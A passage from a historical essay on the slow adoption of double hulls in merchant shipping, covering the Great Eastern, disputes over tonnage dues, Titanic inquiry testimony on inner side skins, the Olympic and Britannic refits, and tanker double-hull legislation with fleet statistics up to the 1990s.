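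Shipbuilding records alone show when a yard built a ship and how many like it followed, but not why the owner ordered it. Pollock thought the cellular bottom spread more because it made steamers cheaper to run than because it made them stronger. He was writing as this happened, so his opinion deserves weight, but it is one man's interpretation of other people's decisions. Ships were also getting longer. In 1869 the *Great Eastern* was the only vessel afloat longer than 400 feet, and by 1884 most large ocean fleets had ships near or above that length. Longer hulls needed the lengthwise stiffening that Scott Russell had recommended. Strength, like ballast, is a benefit separate from protection against rocks, so this need does not support the idea that owners mainly wanted that protection, but it does make it hard to say how much of the spread was due to ballast.

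### Dues on an empty space

For a few years the British government made the double bottom more expensive to own, apparently by accident. Ports charged ships by register tonnage, the official measure of enclosed space, at one ton for every 100 cubic feet. Under the 1854 law then in force, a ship's depth was measured down to her floor, the top of the ordinary framing across her bottom. The inner plating of a double bottom stood higher than an ordinary floor, and the law did not specify which level counted. Lifeboat magazine's *Tonnage Admeasurement. Report of the Royal Commission on Tonnage* lists the water-ballast double bottom as an example of how badly the old rules fitted new ships.

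Denny raised the question around 1879 over four sister ships for the British India company. The Board of Trade wanted to measure down to an imaginary line halfway through the cells, where an ordinary floor would have been. Denny replied that register tonnage was supposed to measure space for cargo, so the measurement should stop at the top of the inner bottom. The Board seems to have feared that owners would put cargo in the cells.

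As a rough example, cells that hold 400 tons of sea water enclose about 14,000 cubic feet. The Board's line would have added about half of that space, or 70 tons, to the ship's register tonnage, and the owner would have paid harbour, dock and light dues on it for the life of the ship. Register tonnage also set the limit on his liability for damage his ship did to others, so a higher figure could increase the damages he had to pay.

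Denny won, but only for bottoms whose cells were part of the ship's structure. The Board kept using its old method for ballast tanks built on top of an ordinary bottom. Pollock called this absurd, because cargo would have fitted better into the cells than into the tanks.

Parliament later settled the matter more broadly in the *Merchant Shipping (Tonnage) Act, 1889*, which the Hongkong Government Gazette's reprint dates to 26 August. Section 5 covered any ship "constructed with a double bottom for water ballast". If a surveyor certified that the space could not hold cargo, stores or fuel, the measurement stopped at the upper side of the inner plating. The certificate addressed the Board's fear, and the section did not distinguish between cells and tanks. Parliament repeated the rule in section 81 of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1894*.

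Both Acts ended charges on the space inside a double bottom, but neither required owners to fit one. Complaints continued, however. In February 1895, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Sir Seymour King complained that the Board would not exempt more than 7,000 cubic feet of ballast space. James Bryce, the Board's president, replied that the law set no limit and that his department knew of no such case.

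It is debatable how much the old rule held back the double bottom. Pollock called Denny's victory the removal of "a serious hindrance", but he lived in Dumbarton, where Denny had its yard, and he plainly despised the Board. The Royal Commission, which heard much more evidence in the early 1880s, reached a different view. Most of that evidence suggested that owners did not design ships to save on dues, and the commissioners had no distinct example of one who did. But they also wrote that the law before 1854 had produced abnormally deep ships because it assumed a ship's depth instead of measuring it, so dues could evidently affect hull design when the saving was large enough. In this case the saving was probably too small to do more than slow the adoption of double bottoms, since about half of new ocean steamers already had cellular bottoms five years before Parliament acted.

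### Coal along the sides

The inner side skin did not spread in the same way. By Walker's reckoning, the plating to extend the inner bottom up the sides would have cost little, but the second skin would have taken up space that a cargo ship's owner could sell. The builders' own reasons came out in testimony after the *Titanic* sank. In place of a second skin, some liners had coal bunkers along both sides. Fast steamers needed enormous bunkers, and designers could put them there or across the ship, between the boiler rooms. The inner wall of a side bunker was a longitudinal bulkhead between the boilers and the sea.

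This was a cheap way to get most of a second skin, since the coal had to go somewhere. It still had a running cost. With bunkers across the ship, stokers had coal directly behind them as they faced the furnaces. With bunkers along the sides, the owner had to pay a large gang of men to wheel it to them. The *Titanic*'s designers chose the first arrangement. Walker listed several liners with the second:

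| Liner | Beside the boilers | Beside the engines |
|---|---|---|
| *Kaiser Wilhelm II* (1903) | side bunkers | inner bottom carried up the sides |
| *Lusitania* and *Mauretania* (1907) | side bunkers | longitudinal bulkheads |
| *Kronprinzessin Cecilie* | bunkers all round | inner bottom carried up the sides |
| *Imperator* (launched 1912) | side bunkers | longitudinal bulkheads |
| *Titanic* (1912) | nothing | nothing |

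One of Walker's captions gives the *Mauretania* a "double skin". Another, closer to the truth, groups her with the *Great Eastern* and the *Titanic* as "two extremes in protection, and a compromise". Bunker walls like the *Mauretania*'s stood 15 to 18 feet inside the hull, against less than 3 feet for Brunel's inner skin, so a hole in the side could let in far more water, which would collect on one side and make the ship lean. Walker admitted that people distrusted longitudinal bulkheads for this reason, but he thought the danger slight if crosswise walls divided the bunkers into short lengths, as they did in the *Mauretania*. The bunker walls also protected only the machinery, while Brunel's inner skin continued to the bow, where the *Titanic*'s damage began.

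In the engine rooms of the two German ships, however, the builders extended the plating of the double bottom up the sides to form a true inner side skin. The *Kaiser Wilhelm II* therefore had an inner side skin along part of her length nine years before the *Titanic* sank.

### Who paid for the protection

Neither the British nor the German owners were left entirely to their own judgement. The British government lent the Cunard Line up to $13 million at 2¾% to build the *Lusitania* and the *Mauretania*, and agreed to pay it $750,000 a year if the ships could average 24½ knots. In return, Cunard had to carry the mail, design both ships so that they could serve as armed cruisers, and hand them over in a war. Walker treated their side protection as borrowed from warships. The terms he reported do not mention side bunkers, so the link between the money and the bulkheads is an inference, though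 a reasonable one.

Walker attributed the German liners' side bunkers and high bulkheads to strict requirements from the immigration authorities and the German Lloyd, which classed ships as Lloyd's Register did in Britain. He said no navy dictated the design. If he was right, the liners are poor examples of voluntary safety. However, he did not quote the requirements, and he admired German thoroughness so much that he may not have examined them closely.

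The Admiralty had tried a cheaper method in the 1870s. It kept a list of merchant steamers that it would consider hiring in wartime, and admitted only ships with good watertight subdivision. Owners had long resisted extra bulkheads because they got in the way of mixed cargo. By Pollock's account, only thirty or forty large merchant steamers before the list could have stayed afloat for even a few minutes after a serious collision. By 1884 nearly every new first-class mail steamer met the standard. Pollock gave the Admiralty much of the credit, but also noted that passenger ships were carrying less cargo, so bulkheads were less of a nuisance.

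James Dunn of the Admiralty published loss figures for the six years to the end of 1882. Each year one in 86 of the listed ships was lost, against one in 25 of the unlisted ships. Only one listed ship sank after a collision. Good bulkheads surely explain some of the difference, but not all. Most of the unlisted ships that were lost had run aground or broken up on rocks, where bulkheads often cannot help, so the listed ships were probably better run too. The numbers are also small. Eleven listed ships were lost in the six years, which at one in 86 a year implies a list of only about 160 ships.

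The list does not explain the side bunkers, because a ship with a single skin along her sides could qualify if her bulkheads were good enough. Still, the mere prospect of government work in a war that might never come seems to have persuaded owners to accept bulkheads across their holds. An inner skin along the whole side of the ship would have taken up more room, and owners were offered no comparable reward for fitting one.

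Large warships adopted the full double hull. Walker wrote that by 1912 every one of them had a double skin up to about the waterline, often with 3 feet or more between the two layers. Navies have good reason to pay for this, because they bear the whole loss when a ship sinks and they expect enemies to attack their ships.

### What remains of the hundred years

Writers have both understated and overstated how much of the double hull spread. Walker concluded that merchant builders had abandoned the inner skin, a few pages after praising the one in the *Kaiser Wilhelm II*. Lebiedowski's master's thesis, *The Technological Origins of the Modern Ocean Liners* (2005), argues that all the giant liners of the twentieth century followed the *Great Eastern*'s cellular bottom, watertight compartments and ribless hull. He is right about the bottom, and his case that her design was a technical success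 usefully corrects histories that treat her as a complete failure. But the *Titanic* had ribs, 3 feet apart for much of her length, and a resemblance between two ships does not prove that one designer copied the other. The cellular bottom reached merchant yards partly through Reed's warships and spread among ships that needed ballast.

The statement that nobody saw such a hull "again in a ship for 100 years" is wrong if taken literally, because navies built double-skinned ships throughout the later part of that period. The double bottom returned about eighty years sooner than that statement would mean, and a partial inner side skin had returned in a merchant ship by 1903.

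The claim that the double hull was not copied holds only for a complete double hull over most of a merchant ship's length. None of the merchant ships that Pollock and Walker described had one between the *Great Eastern* and the *Titanic*. The gap is fifty-four years rather than a hundred, because owners added inner side skins to some liners in refits in 1912 and 1913. It could be shorter still, because the books cover only notable steamers, and Britain alone had more than 15,000 merchant vessels in 1880. Builder's plans showing a complete double hull on a single lesser-known cargo ship could be enough to shorten it.

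## Testimony after the Titanic: why builders left out the inner side skin

After the *Titanic* hit an iceberg and sank in April 1912, killing more than 1,500 people, the men who designed ocean liners had to explain their choices in public. Lord Mersey, who led the British government's inquiry, questioned them about double skins, bulkheads and watertight decks.

Edward Wilding had the most to explain because he was a naval architect at Harland & Wolff, the Belfast firm that built the Titanic, and Thomas Andrews, who had run the firm's design department, had died in the sinking.

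### Wilding's objections to a second skin

Edward Wilding told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that the *Titanic* had a double bottom along about nine-tenths of her length, generally 5 feet 3 inches deep (*Testimony of Edward Wilding, cont*). In her engine and boiler rooms it continued round the bilges, because a ship that runs aground usually leans a little and damages them. Wilding later told the inquiry that very few ships had a double bottom that reached so high. Above the bilges, though, only a single skin about an inch thick kept the sea out.

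Mersey asked Wilding for the advantages and disadvantages of carrying the second skin higher. Wilding said that it would protect the ship from minor damage, but that it would take up room and leave a gap too narrow even for coal. He worried more about corrosion. Crews would neglect a high, narrow space that they could hardly get into, and rust might weaken the outer plating without anyone noticing. The second skin could therefore make a ship more dangerous as it aged. The double bottom did not have this problem, because a man could walk through it almost without stooping.

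Mersey replied that the navy managed to look after such spaces. Wilding said that the navy had more time and labour for upkeep than most commercial owners. Mersey then asked whether spending more money would solve the problem, and Wilding answered that it would take "more money, and more careful supervision and more pains taken". He added that commercial experience of such structures had not been encouraging, but he did not name the ships involved. His corrosion argument was thus largely about the cost of upkeep, which a builder's price for the steel would not include.

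Wilding also doubted that a second skin would have held against the iceberg. Near the bow, a spiral staircase for the stokers ran down inside watertight walls, whose nearest corner stood about 3 feet 3 inches from the ship's side. Witnesses had seen water at the foot of the stairs, so the ice must have broken through both the side and the wall. Wilding treated the wall as a second skin that had failed, and it stood slightly further from the ship's side than Brunel's inner skin had.

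This is fair evidence about one spot near the bow, but the damage was not equally deep everywhere. Wilding agreed that a second skin would certainly have protected against lesser damage, and probably against the damage that a stoker named Barrett had described in the boiler rooms. The next day at the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, Mersey asked whether water would have entered No. 4 boiler room, where it had risen slowly from below, if the double skin had been higher, and Wilding answered, "Certainly not."

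The Nelson Evening Mail's *Steamship Building* (1912) reported that his firm had always strongly opposed the double skin in merchant ships. He was less definite when Mersey's inquiry asked him about it directly, calling it "a matter which I may say we have under consideration".

### Twelve square feet

Wilding estimated the size of the damage from the speed at which the ship filled. About 16,000 tons of water entered in 40 minutes, which implied holes totalling about 12 square feet. A single slit of that area along some 200 feet of the ship's side would be only three-quarters of an inch wide, so he thought the ice had made a series of separate holes. Even the lowest estimate of the *Great Eastern*'s gash is more than 25 times Wilding's 12 square feet, so Walker considerably understated the difference when he said that her damage was probably greater than the *Titanic*'s.

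The comparison favors Brunel's ship less than it seems to, because whether a ship sinks depends on how many compartments a hole opens, while the hole's area mostly affects how fast she fills. By Wilding's calculations, the *Titanic* could have floated with any three of her damaged forward compartments flooded. She could not float with these five flooded: the forepeak (the small compartment at the bow), the three holds behind it, and No. 6 boiler room behind those. His figures suggest that she would have survived if an inner side skin had kept No. 6 dry. Wilding did not draw that conclusion himself, and stressed instead that no arrangement of the forward bulkheads could have saved her.

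Mersey reported on 30 July 1912. He had five expert assessors, and the inquiry's *Effect of Additional Subdivision on Flotation* gives their advice on several changes to the design:

| Change to the *Titanic* | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Double bottom carried further up the sides | Some boiler rooms would probably have stayed dry |
| Longitudinal bulkheads added to the transverse ones | She would have stayed afloat, with a list that the crew could correct with water ballast |
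| A watertight deck across the tops of the bulkheads | She would have stayed afloat if No. 4 boiler room was undamaged, but otherwise would have needed a higher bulkhead too |

Mersey accepted that a higher double bottom would have been an advantage in the *Titanic*, but said the disadvantages might outweigh it in some other ships. He left the general question open and, in the inquiry's *Recommendations*, asked a new Bulkhead Committee to consider whether ships should have a double skin carried above the waterline, a longitudinal bulkhead on each side, or both.

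### Cunard's architect disagrees

Wilding had stronger objections to longitudinal bulkheads that enclosed side bunkers. In the inquiry's *Testimony of Edward Wilding, recalled*, he pointed out that the coal had to come out through watertight doors, which stood open as long as the ship was steaming and became clogged with coal dust. If the bunkers on one side flooded, the trapped water would make the ship list, and the crew could not lower the boats on the other side. Such a list, he said, "practically destroys the value of half your boats". He later added that a ship with 300 or 400 feet of one side open to the sea would probably roll over.

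Leonard Peskett, the Cunard Line's naval architect, had used side bunkers in the *Lusitania* and the *Mauretania*. He heard Wilding's evidence and disagreed with most of it. In the inquiry's *Testimony of Leonard Peskett*, he called the combination of transverse and longitudinal bulkheads the best for very large ships. Hydraulic pressure closed the doors of his principal bunkers, and he had never known one to fail, even with coal in the way. The crew could correct a list by letting water into the opposite side.

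Mersey called this last idea "rather heroic", and Peskett admitted that nobody had tested it. When a lawyer suggested the operation might be ticklish, Peskett said no, in what Mersey described as a speculative tone.

The two architects then worked out what would have happened to the *Mauretania* in a similar accident. Their joint memorandum, in the inquiry's later *Testimony of Edward Wilding, recalled*, concluded that she would have stayed afloat, leaning at 15 to 20 degrees. It covered damage as far as the foremost boiler room and left open the effect of damage further aft. Wilding added that they had to assume flooding in the bunkers on the undamaged side, or the water would have risen over the bulkheads.

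This is probably the inquiry's best technical evidence, because each man signed a result that partly hurt his own case. Wilding accepted that his rival's design would have survived, and Peskett accepted that it would have leaned far enough to make half the boats very hard to launch. In May 1915 a German torpedo hit the *Lusitania*. She leaned heavily to starboard, the crew struggled to launch the boats on the port side, and she sank in about eighteen minutes. A torpedo does far more damage than the ice did, but the danger Wilding had described was real.

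Peskett's evidence also leaves it unclear whether Cunard fitted side bunkers because the Admiralty was helping to pay for the ships. In the inquiry's *Testimony of Leonard Peskett, cont*, he insisted that the bunkers were in the original design before the Admiralty became involved, but he had just agreed that protection against gunfire was one of the reasons for the plan. Wilding said the Admiralty always liked to see such bunkers in ships it might hire. Cunard may have designed them with a subsidy in mind, or Peskett may have wanted the credit for them.

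The architects also differed over watertight decks. Wilding accepted that one near the waterline might have saved the *Titanic*, but said that if water got in above it, the air trapped below could capsize the ship. Peskett thought good subdivision could prevent this, and he was putting a continuous watertight deck into Cunard's next liner, the *Aquitania*. William Archer, a ship surveyor at the Board of Trade, told the inquiry that such a deck would have been feasible in the *Titanic*, but he thought it would "seriously impair the commercial efficiency of the vessel" in most ships that carried cargo (*Testimony of William D. Archer, cont*).

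### Fifty years of decline?

Walker finished his book while Mersey was still hearing evidence, and he was much less patient with practical difficulties. He argued that shipbuilders after the *Great Eastern* had kept only one of her safety devices, the double bottom, and had given up the inner side skin, the longitudinal bulkheads, the watertight decks and the high transverse bulkheads. He thought a designer should first use as much steel as he needed to make the hull unsinkable, and only then add decks and engines with whatever weight remained.

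Walker's best example of trading safety for economy was putting the *Titanic*'s coal directly behind the stokers, which saved the wages of extra men but left the sides of the boiler rooms unprotected. He wanted the law to require side bunkers in all large ocean-going passenger steamers.

The decline was less steady than he made out. His own table shows that the *Titanic*'s transverse bulkheads were closer together than the *Great Eastern*'s main ones, averaging 53 feet apart rather than 68, though they were much lower. In 1888, halfway through the supposed decline, the naval architect J. H. Biles designed the *City of Paris* with fourteen high bulkheads and no doors in them. An engine accident later flooded the ship's two largest compartments 150 miles from Ireland, and it drifted for three days, but no passengers died. Biles had argued for more subdivision long before he advised Mersey on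 it as one of his assessors in 1912.

Other builders had also tried bulkheads without doors. According to Chirnside's *Olympic & Titanic*, the owners of several earlier liners found them unworkable and had to cut openings in them later. This does not fit well with the theory that firms keep safety features built into their equipment. Firms seem willing to compromise such features when they interfere with daily work.

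White's calculation that the *Great Eastern* had a relatively light structure partly supports Walker. If a double-hulled ship could weigh less for her size than modern ships, weight alone was a poor reason to leave out the inner skin. But Brunel's inner skin strengthened the hull. The *Titanic*'s builders got strength from deep frames and heavy decks, so an inner skin would have added steel to a hull that was already strong enough. Wilding's main complaints, moreover, were lost space and upkeep, and a lighter double hull would take up just as much room.

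Walker's diagnosis was also not quite consistent. He wrote that engineers neglected safety more through inadvertence than indifference, and that only a great disaster made them notice. But a designer who puts the coal behind the stokers to save wages has made a choice, even if he has underestimated the risk.

### The lifeboat bargain

Walker blamed the Board of Trade for a feeble rule that ships need only survive the flooding of two compartments, but the Board could not require even that. The inquiry's *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels* states that the Board had express power to insist only on four watertight bulkheads, which Mersey thought quite inadequate.

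The Board instead offered to relax its lifeboat rules for ships with better watertight subdivision. The rules required a basic set of boats and, in many cases, additional boats or rafts. Under Rule 12, an owner could leave out half of the additional ones if the ship could float in moderate weather with any two compartments open to the sea. The reasoning was that a ship that stayed afloat would not need them. In the inquiry's *Testimony of Sir Walter J. Howell, cont*, the Attorney-General put this to Mersey, who replied, "Of course, obviously."

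In 1890 the Board appointed a Bulkheads Committee to define the well-divided ship on which the bargain depended. Its chairman was Sir Edward Harland, the founder of Harland & Wolff. The committee experimented for about a year, and the inquiry's *Report of Bulkheads Committee* reprints its 1891 conclusions. Passenger steamers at least 425 feet long, and cross-Channel steamers of any length, should survive the flooding of any two adjoining compartments. Smaller ships could meet lower standards, because more bulkheads would shorten their holds and "impair their value for commercial purposes". The committee also proposed extending the bargain so that a ship that met its standard would need no additional boats at all.

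The committee's report set no standard for inner side skins, and it gave owners little reason to fit longitudinal bulkheads, because a compartment divided lengthwise still counted as one unless the owner could show that flooding one side would not make the ship lean dangerously. Wilding quoted this passage to Mersey in his firm's defence, without mentioning that the firm's founder had chaired the committee.

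In February 1895 Sir John Leng, the MP for Dundee, asked the Board to make the committee's recommendations compulsory. According to Hansard, the Board's president replied that he expected "much resistance" to such a law. Harland, by then an MP, asked whether a great many new ocean steamers had already adopted the recommendations voluntarily. The president said a good many had, but he would not say what proportion.

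A better number came out only in 1912. In eighteen years, owners in the world's largest merchant fleet had asked the Board to examine their ships' subdivision under Rule 12 in 103 cases, fewer than six a year, and 69 of the ships had passed.

The small number does not prove that few ships met the standard. The *Titanic* met it, but her owners never applied under Rule 12. Wilding told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that her bulkheads kept about twice the recommended margin above the water. The reward for applying may have been too small, because permission to carry fewer boats was of no use to owners who already carried more than the law required. In 1915 Wilding said that nearly all British passenger steamers carried slightly more than required, in the *Deposition of Edward Wilding, contd* from the Limitation of Liability Hearings, part of an American court case over the disaster.

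The two-compartment standard was voluntary, and the *Titanic*'s builders exceeded it. They treated it as a serious design requirement and drew up a plan to check every pair of adjoining compartments, but the standard was too low for the accident that happened.

The Board's officials preferred bargains to orders because they believed fixed rules held back improvement. In 1887 one of them told a parliamentary committee that a law had once required two bulkheads, and that builders soon fitted four, five or six after it was repealed. Mersey had heard that owners added the bulkheads to get insurance, because Lloyd's began to require more of them at about that time. Either explanation is possible, but the second fits what the theory predicts when insurers can inspect ships.

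Mersey recommended ending the lifeboat bargain. Ships should carry boats for everyone on board, he wrote, however well their builders had divided them.

### Second skins for the *Olympic* and the *Britannic*

The White Star Line, which had owned the *Titanic*, decided to give her two sister ships inner skins without waiting for the new committee, though no law required them. Its chairman, Bruce Ismay, told the American inquiry that the unfinished sister would have one. In the autumn of 1912 the older sister, the *Olympic*, went back to Harland & Wolff for five months to have one fitted.

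The work closely resembled what Walker had proposed that July. The builders fixed plating about half an inch thick to the inner edges of the *Olympic*'s deep frames, leaving a gap of 2½ to 3 feet between the plating and the outer hull for most of the plating's height. Titanicology's *Modifications to Olympic Following the Titanic Disaster* adds that the new skin left so little space in one boiler room that the builders had to replace a boiler with a smaller one. They also raised five bulkheads and added another.

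The *Olympic*'s inner side skin was only partial. A minister told the House of Commons that it ran from the forward bunker to the after end of the turbine room, and up to the first deck above the waterline (Hansard, 1913). It protected the boilers and engines but left a single skin along the holds near the bow, where the *Titanic*'s damage began. The higher bulkheads were meant to limit flooding there. With them, the *Olympic* could float with her six foremost compartments flooded, or with any one of four other groups of six, but not with every possible combination of six.

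The Gisborne Times' *Mammoth Liner's New Skin* (1913) put the cost of the refit at nearly £300,000, but this is a poor guide to the cost of the skin because it also covered new pumping pipes, extra passenger accommodation, a café and dog kennels. The yard also had to remove boilers and a funnel. The raised bulkheads left awkward steps in the decks, a minor inconvenience for passengers.

A better estimate exists for the new sister ship, first called the *Gigantic* and later the *Britannic*. Ocean Liners Magazine's *White Star Doubled-Down on Gigantic* quotes an August 1912 *New York Sun* report that an inner shell would cost an extra $350,000, then about £72,000. The newspaper called this a small item compared with the loss of 250,000 cubic feet of space.

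The *Sun*'s figure would have been about 5% of all the enclosed space in a ship of the *Olympic*'s size, which looks too high. The *Olympic*'s inner skin ran alongside eight compartments, for about 425 feet. With a gap 3 feet wide and about 30 feet high on each side, it would have taken up less than 80,000 cubic feet, or under 2% of the enclosed space. Wilding called the *Britannic*'s arrangement almost identical. The *Sun* may have assumed the skin ran the whole length of the ship, or counted space that became awkward to use.

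The *Britannic* never carried a paying passenger. The government took her as a hospital ship, and on 21 November 1916 she hit a mine in the Aegean Sea, or by some accounts a torpedo hit her. She sank in less than an hour, much faster than the *Titanic*.

The Britannic's inner skin had little chance to help because the explosion, by the usual account, was near the bow, forward of where the skin began. The blast damaged the stokers' passage, which let water into the foremost boiler room, and a watertight door behind that room failed to close. This flooded about as many compartments as her designers had allowed for. But nurses had opened portholes to air the wards, and the sea came in through them as the bow sank. Her captain also tried to steam for the nearest island, which pushed more water into the ship. Her loss is therefore weak evidence against the double hull, and better evidence that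 partial protection can fail where its coverage ends.

### Passenger ships still need only a double bottom

Archibald Denny, of the Dumbarton shipbuilding family, chaired the new Bulkhead Committee, and in January 1914 the main seafaring nations signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. The committee and the convention both concentrated on the spacing of transverse bulkheads, and neither led to a general rule requiring passenger ships to have an inner side skin. The First World War kept the convention from taking effect as planned, and governments replaced it in 1929.

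The present version requires passenger ships to have a double bottom that runs, as far as is practicable, from near the bow to near the stern and protects the hull to the turn of the bilge. For the sides, designers must show by calculation that the ship is likely enough to survive a wide range of damage. They can achieve this with an inner side skin or more bulkheads. In 2012 a rock tore open the side of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* above her double bottom. She capsized, and 32 people died.

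More than a century after the *Titanic*, the law still does not require passenger ships to have double hulls, so it is wrong to say that double hulls returned to these ships when the law required them.

### Which explanation fits best

Nearly everyone who gave an explanation had a stake in it. Wilding's firm had built the *Titanic*, Peskett's company was selling passages on rival ships, and the Board's officials had approved the *Titanic*'s design. Walker was selling a book that argued a case. Their concessions are therefore more useful than their claims, especially Wilding's admissions that a higher skin would have kept water out of No. 4 boiler room and that upkeep was partly a question of money.

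Wilding did not mention the *Great Eastern*'s commercial failure among his objections to an inner side skin. That failure may well have put off owners in the 1860s, but by 1912 builders had newer reasons for leaving the skin out.

Weak rules also only partly explain why builders left out the inner skin. The Board could not have ordered one, but the strictest standard before it did not include one either. If Parliament had made the 1891 recommendations compulsory, as Leng wanted, the *Titanic* would still have complied.

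Some evidence suggests that complacency played a part. Chirnside notes that builders and owners had described many liners before 1912 as practically unsinkable. Wilding told Mersey that he had never considered watertight decks for the *Titanic*, and he recalled in the Limitation of Liability Hearings that meetings with her owners dealt mainly with matters such as ventilation, upholstery and decoration. But he had detailed objections to the second skin ready, which suggests that the firm had thought about it.

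That leaves cost and doubt about whether the skin would work. White Star's change of mind helps to separate them. Between March and August 1912, steel became no cheaper, the gap between the skins no easier to paint, and the law no stricter. Nobody had shown that a second skin would stop deep damage, and Wilding thought the collision was evidence that it would not. Yet the company decided to fit a second skin in each of two ships. Neither the cost in itself nor the doubts can have been decisive, since the company went ahead within months despite both. It now stood to gain more from the skin, because a serious accident seemed likely and passengers who had never asked about bulkheads wanted to know whether the ship would float.

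This fits the adoption condition well, although one company in the months after a famous disaster is a small sample. It also suggests that much of the gain came from reassuring customers, who could read about the new skin in the newspapers before buying a ticket.

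## Tanker statistics: double hulls before and after the law required them

White Star could hope that a second skin would bring its passengers back, but tanker owners had no passengers to reassure. If the adoption condition is right, they had less reason than almost anyone to pay for a double hull. The law also eventually forced them to fit one, so their record comes closest to the story behind the prediction about AI.

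### Keeping the oil in

A tanker's inner hull is mainly there to keep the oil in, whereas the *Great Eastern*'s kept the sea out. A hole in a loaded cargo tank seldom sinks the ship, because the tank is already full of liquid. Some oil runs out, the ship rises slightly, and it can often reach port. The owner has to repair the plating, but most of the damage is to beaches and fishing grounds.

In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. At about $20 a barrel, the lost oil was worth roughly $5 million. The clean-up alone cost more than $2 billion, according to *Tanker Spills* (1991), a National Research Council committee's comparison of tanker designs. Exxon could afford that, but a company that owned one or two old tankers could not.

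Claims after 38 large spills in American waters clustered around $28,000 for each ton spilled, when a ton of crude was worth about $150. These claims understate the harm because they cover only what the law lets people claim. The international compensation fund, for example, paid for clean-up and lost earnings but not for damage to the sea itself, unless somebody could show a loss of market value. Payment could also take many years. Appeals over the *Amoco Cadiz*, which spilled its cargo off Brittany in 1978, were only beginning twelve years later.

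### No ballast to save

Few tankers had even the double bottom that other merchant ships had adopted since the 1870s. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Oil Transportation by Tankers* (1975), a report for the US Congress, described double bottoms as common on general cargo and passenger ships but rare on tankers.

The most likely reason is ballast. A tanker returns empty after delivering its oil, so it needs as much ballast as a collier did, but its crew could pump sea water into the empty cargo tanks. The National Research Council noted that separate ballast tanks were almost unknown in tankers until after the Second World War, apart from small ones at the ends of the ship. Other owners had fitted double bottoms to save money on ballast, but tanker owners had no such saving to gain because their water ballast was already free.

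This is probably the best evidence in shipping history for the theory's first prediction. The same yards built both kinds of ship, and both faced the same rocks, but the feature spread only where it had a side benefit. The comparison is imperfect because oil vapour can leak into an empty space under a cargo tank and explode, which gave tanker owners another reason to be wary of the feature.

The exceptions were built that way for other reasons. Combination carriers, which took ore on one voyage and oil on another, often had double bottoms because ore needs a strong, flat floor. Liquefied natural gas is cold enough to make ordinary steel brittle, so it has to be carried in insulated tanks separate from the hull. Designers of gas and chemical carriers also gave some thought to collisions, because those cargoes could kill the crew. None of these ships is evidence that owners would pay for a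 second hull to protect a coastline from crude oil.

Barges are a more awkward case. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Study Reveals Double Hulls Will Raise Shipping Costs* reported that the US Coast Guard, in studying the cost of compulsory double hulls, expected large barge operators to notice little difference because they already used them widely. Barges constantly knock against piers, locks and tugs, so one guess is that a second hull saved their owners money on small accidents.

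### From a rejected proposal to a worldwide rule

Pumping sea water into oily tanks harmed others, because crews later pumped the dirty water back into the sea. In 1973 governments met in London, under the United Nations agency now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), to agree on a convention against pollution from ships. The United States proposed double bottoms for large new tankers, but the other delegations did not accept this. The conference required only that the largest new tankers carry their ballast in separate tanks. In January 1975 Senator Warren Magnuson introduced a bill to require double bottoms on new American tankers above 20,000 deadweight tons, a measure of how much weight a ship can carry. The bill did not become law in that form.

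The United States tried again in 1978, after a series of tanker accidents near its coasts, and obtained a compromise. On new tankers above 20,000 tons, the ballast tanks had to shield 30 to 45% of the ship's sides and bottom. Once owners had to set aside space for ballast anyway, putting that space around the cargo cost much less than before.

But separate ballast tanks made some spills worse. Ships needed deeper hulls to carry the same amount of oil, so the oil stood higher above the waterline and pushed harder through any hole in the bottom. The National Research Council cited a Coast Guard estimate that the expected spill in a grounding rose by up to 90% in many of these designs.

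After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress stopped waiting for international agreement. The oil industry asked it to wait for a government study of tanker design, but the Oil Pollution Act became law on 18 August 1990, some months before the study came out. The Act required double hulls on tankers trading to the United States if they were ordered after June 1990 or delivered after 1993. Existing single-hulled tankers had to leave American waters by 2010 at the latest. Those with a double bottom or double sides could stay until 2015, as could ships that unloaded at a deepwater port or into smaller vessels more than 60 miles offshore.

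The IMO followed with its own rule in 1992. From July 1993, new tankers above 5,000 tons had to have either a double hull or a mid-deck design. Existing single-hull tankers could trade until they were 25 to 30 years old, so the last of them would have retired around 2023.

Two wrecks brought that date forward. The *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, and the *Prestige* broke up off north-western Spain in November 2002. Both were old single-hulled ships carrying heavy fuel oil, which is very hard to clean up. In 2001 the IMO agreed to retire most single-hulled tankers by 2015, and in 2003 it moved the main deadline to 2010, with some exceptions until 2015. The European Union banned single-hulled tankers carrying heavy fuel oil from its ports in October 2003.

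Both ships had weak structures that failed in storms, and neither had hit a rock. A second hull gives little protection against structural failure. Replacing old ships with new ones probably helped, whatever kind of hull the new ones had.

### Four per cent in 1990

The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) gives the best count of the world fleet. It covers tankers above 10,000 deadweight tons, about 3,300 ships, and gives each type's share of the total tonnage:

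| Year | Double hull | Single hull, built before 1980 | Single hull, built 1980 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 4.0% | 65.1% | 30.9% |
| 1994 | 10.1% | 51.2% | 38.7% |

132 years after the launch of the *Great Eastern*, about 4% of the world's tanker capacity was in double-hulled ships. The share among crude carriers may have been lower, if that figure includes chemical tankers that also carried oil.

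In the four years after Congress passed the Act, the share of newer single hulls (last column) rose by nearly 8 percentage points, while the share of double hulls rose by about 6, so shipyards apparently delivered more single-hulled than double-hulled capacity in that period.

A tanker lasts 20 to 30 years, so the makeup of the fleet lags far behind owners' decisions. Orders for new ships are a better guide to what owners wanted. According to Maritime Reporter (1992), a trade magazine, tankers with double sides, double bottoms or complete double hulls made up 28% of the tonnage on order in May 1992. The share was hardly higher for later deliveries, at about 28% for 1992, 27% for 1993 and 31% for 1994. Some of these ships had only double sides or a double bottom, so the share with a complete double hull was lower.

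When those orders were placed, the American law was in force, but the IMO rule did not yet apply to new orders. Owners who didn't intend to enter American ports could still choose between single and double hulls, and most chose single hulls.

### Conoco and other early buyers

A few companies chose double hulls before the law required them. In April 1990, four months before the Act, the oil company Conoco ordered two double-hulled tankers and announced that all its new tankers would have double hulls. Oil & Gas Journal's *Conoco Maps Broad Program Designed to Protect Environment* (1990) called this a first for an American company. The policy was part of an environmental programme that Conoco expected to cost more than $50 million a year. Conoco's president, Constantine Nicandros, said that studies of the safety benefits were still under way but that the company could not wait for them.

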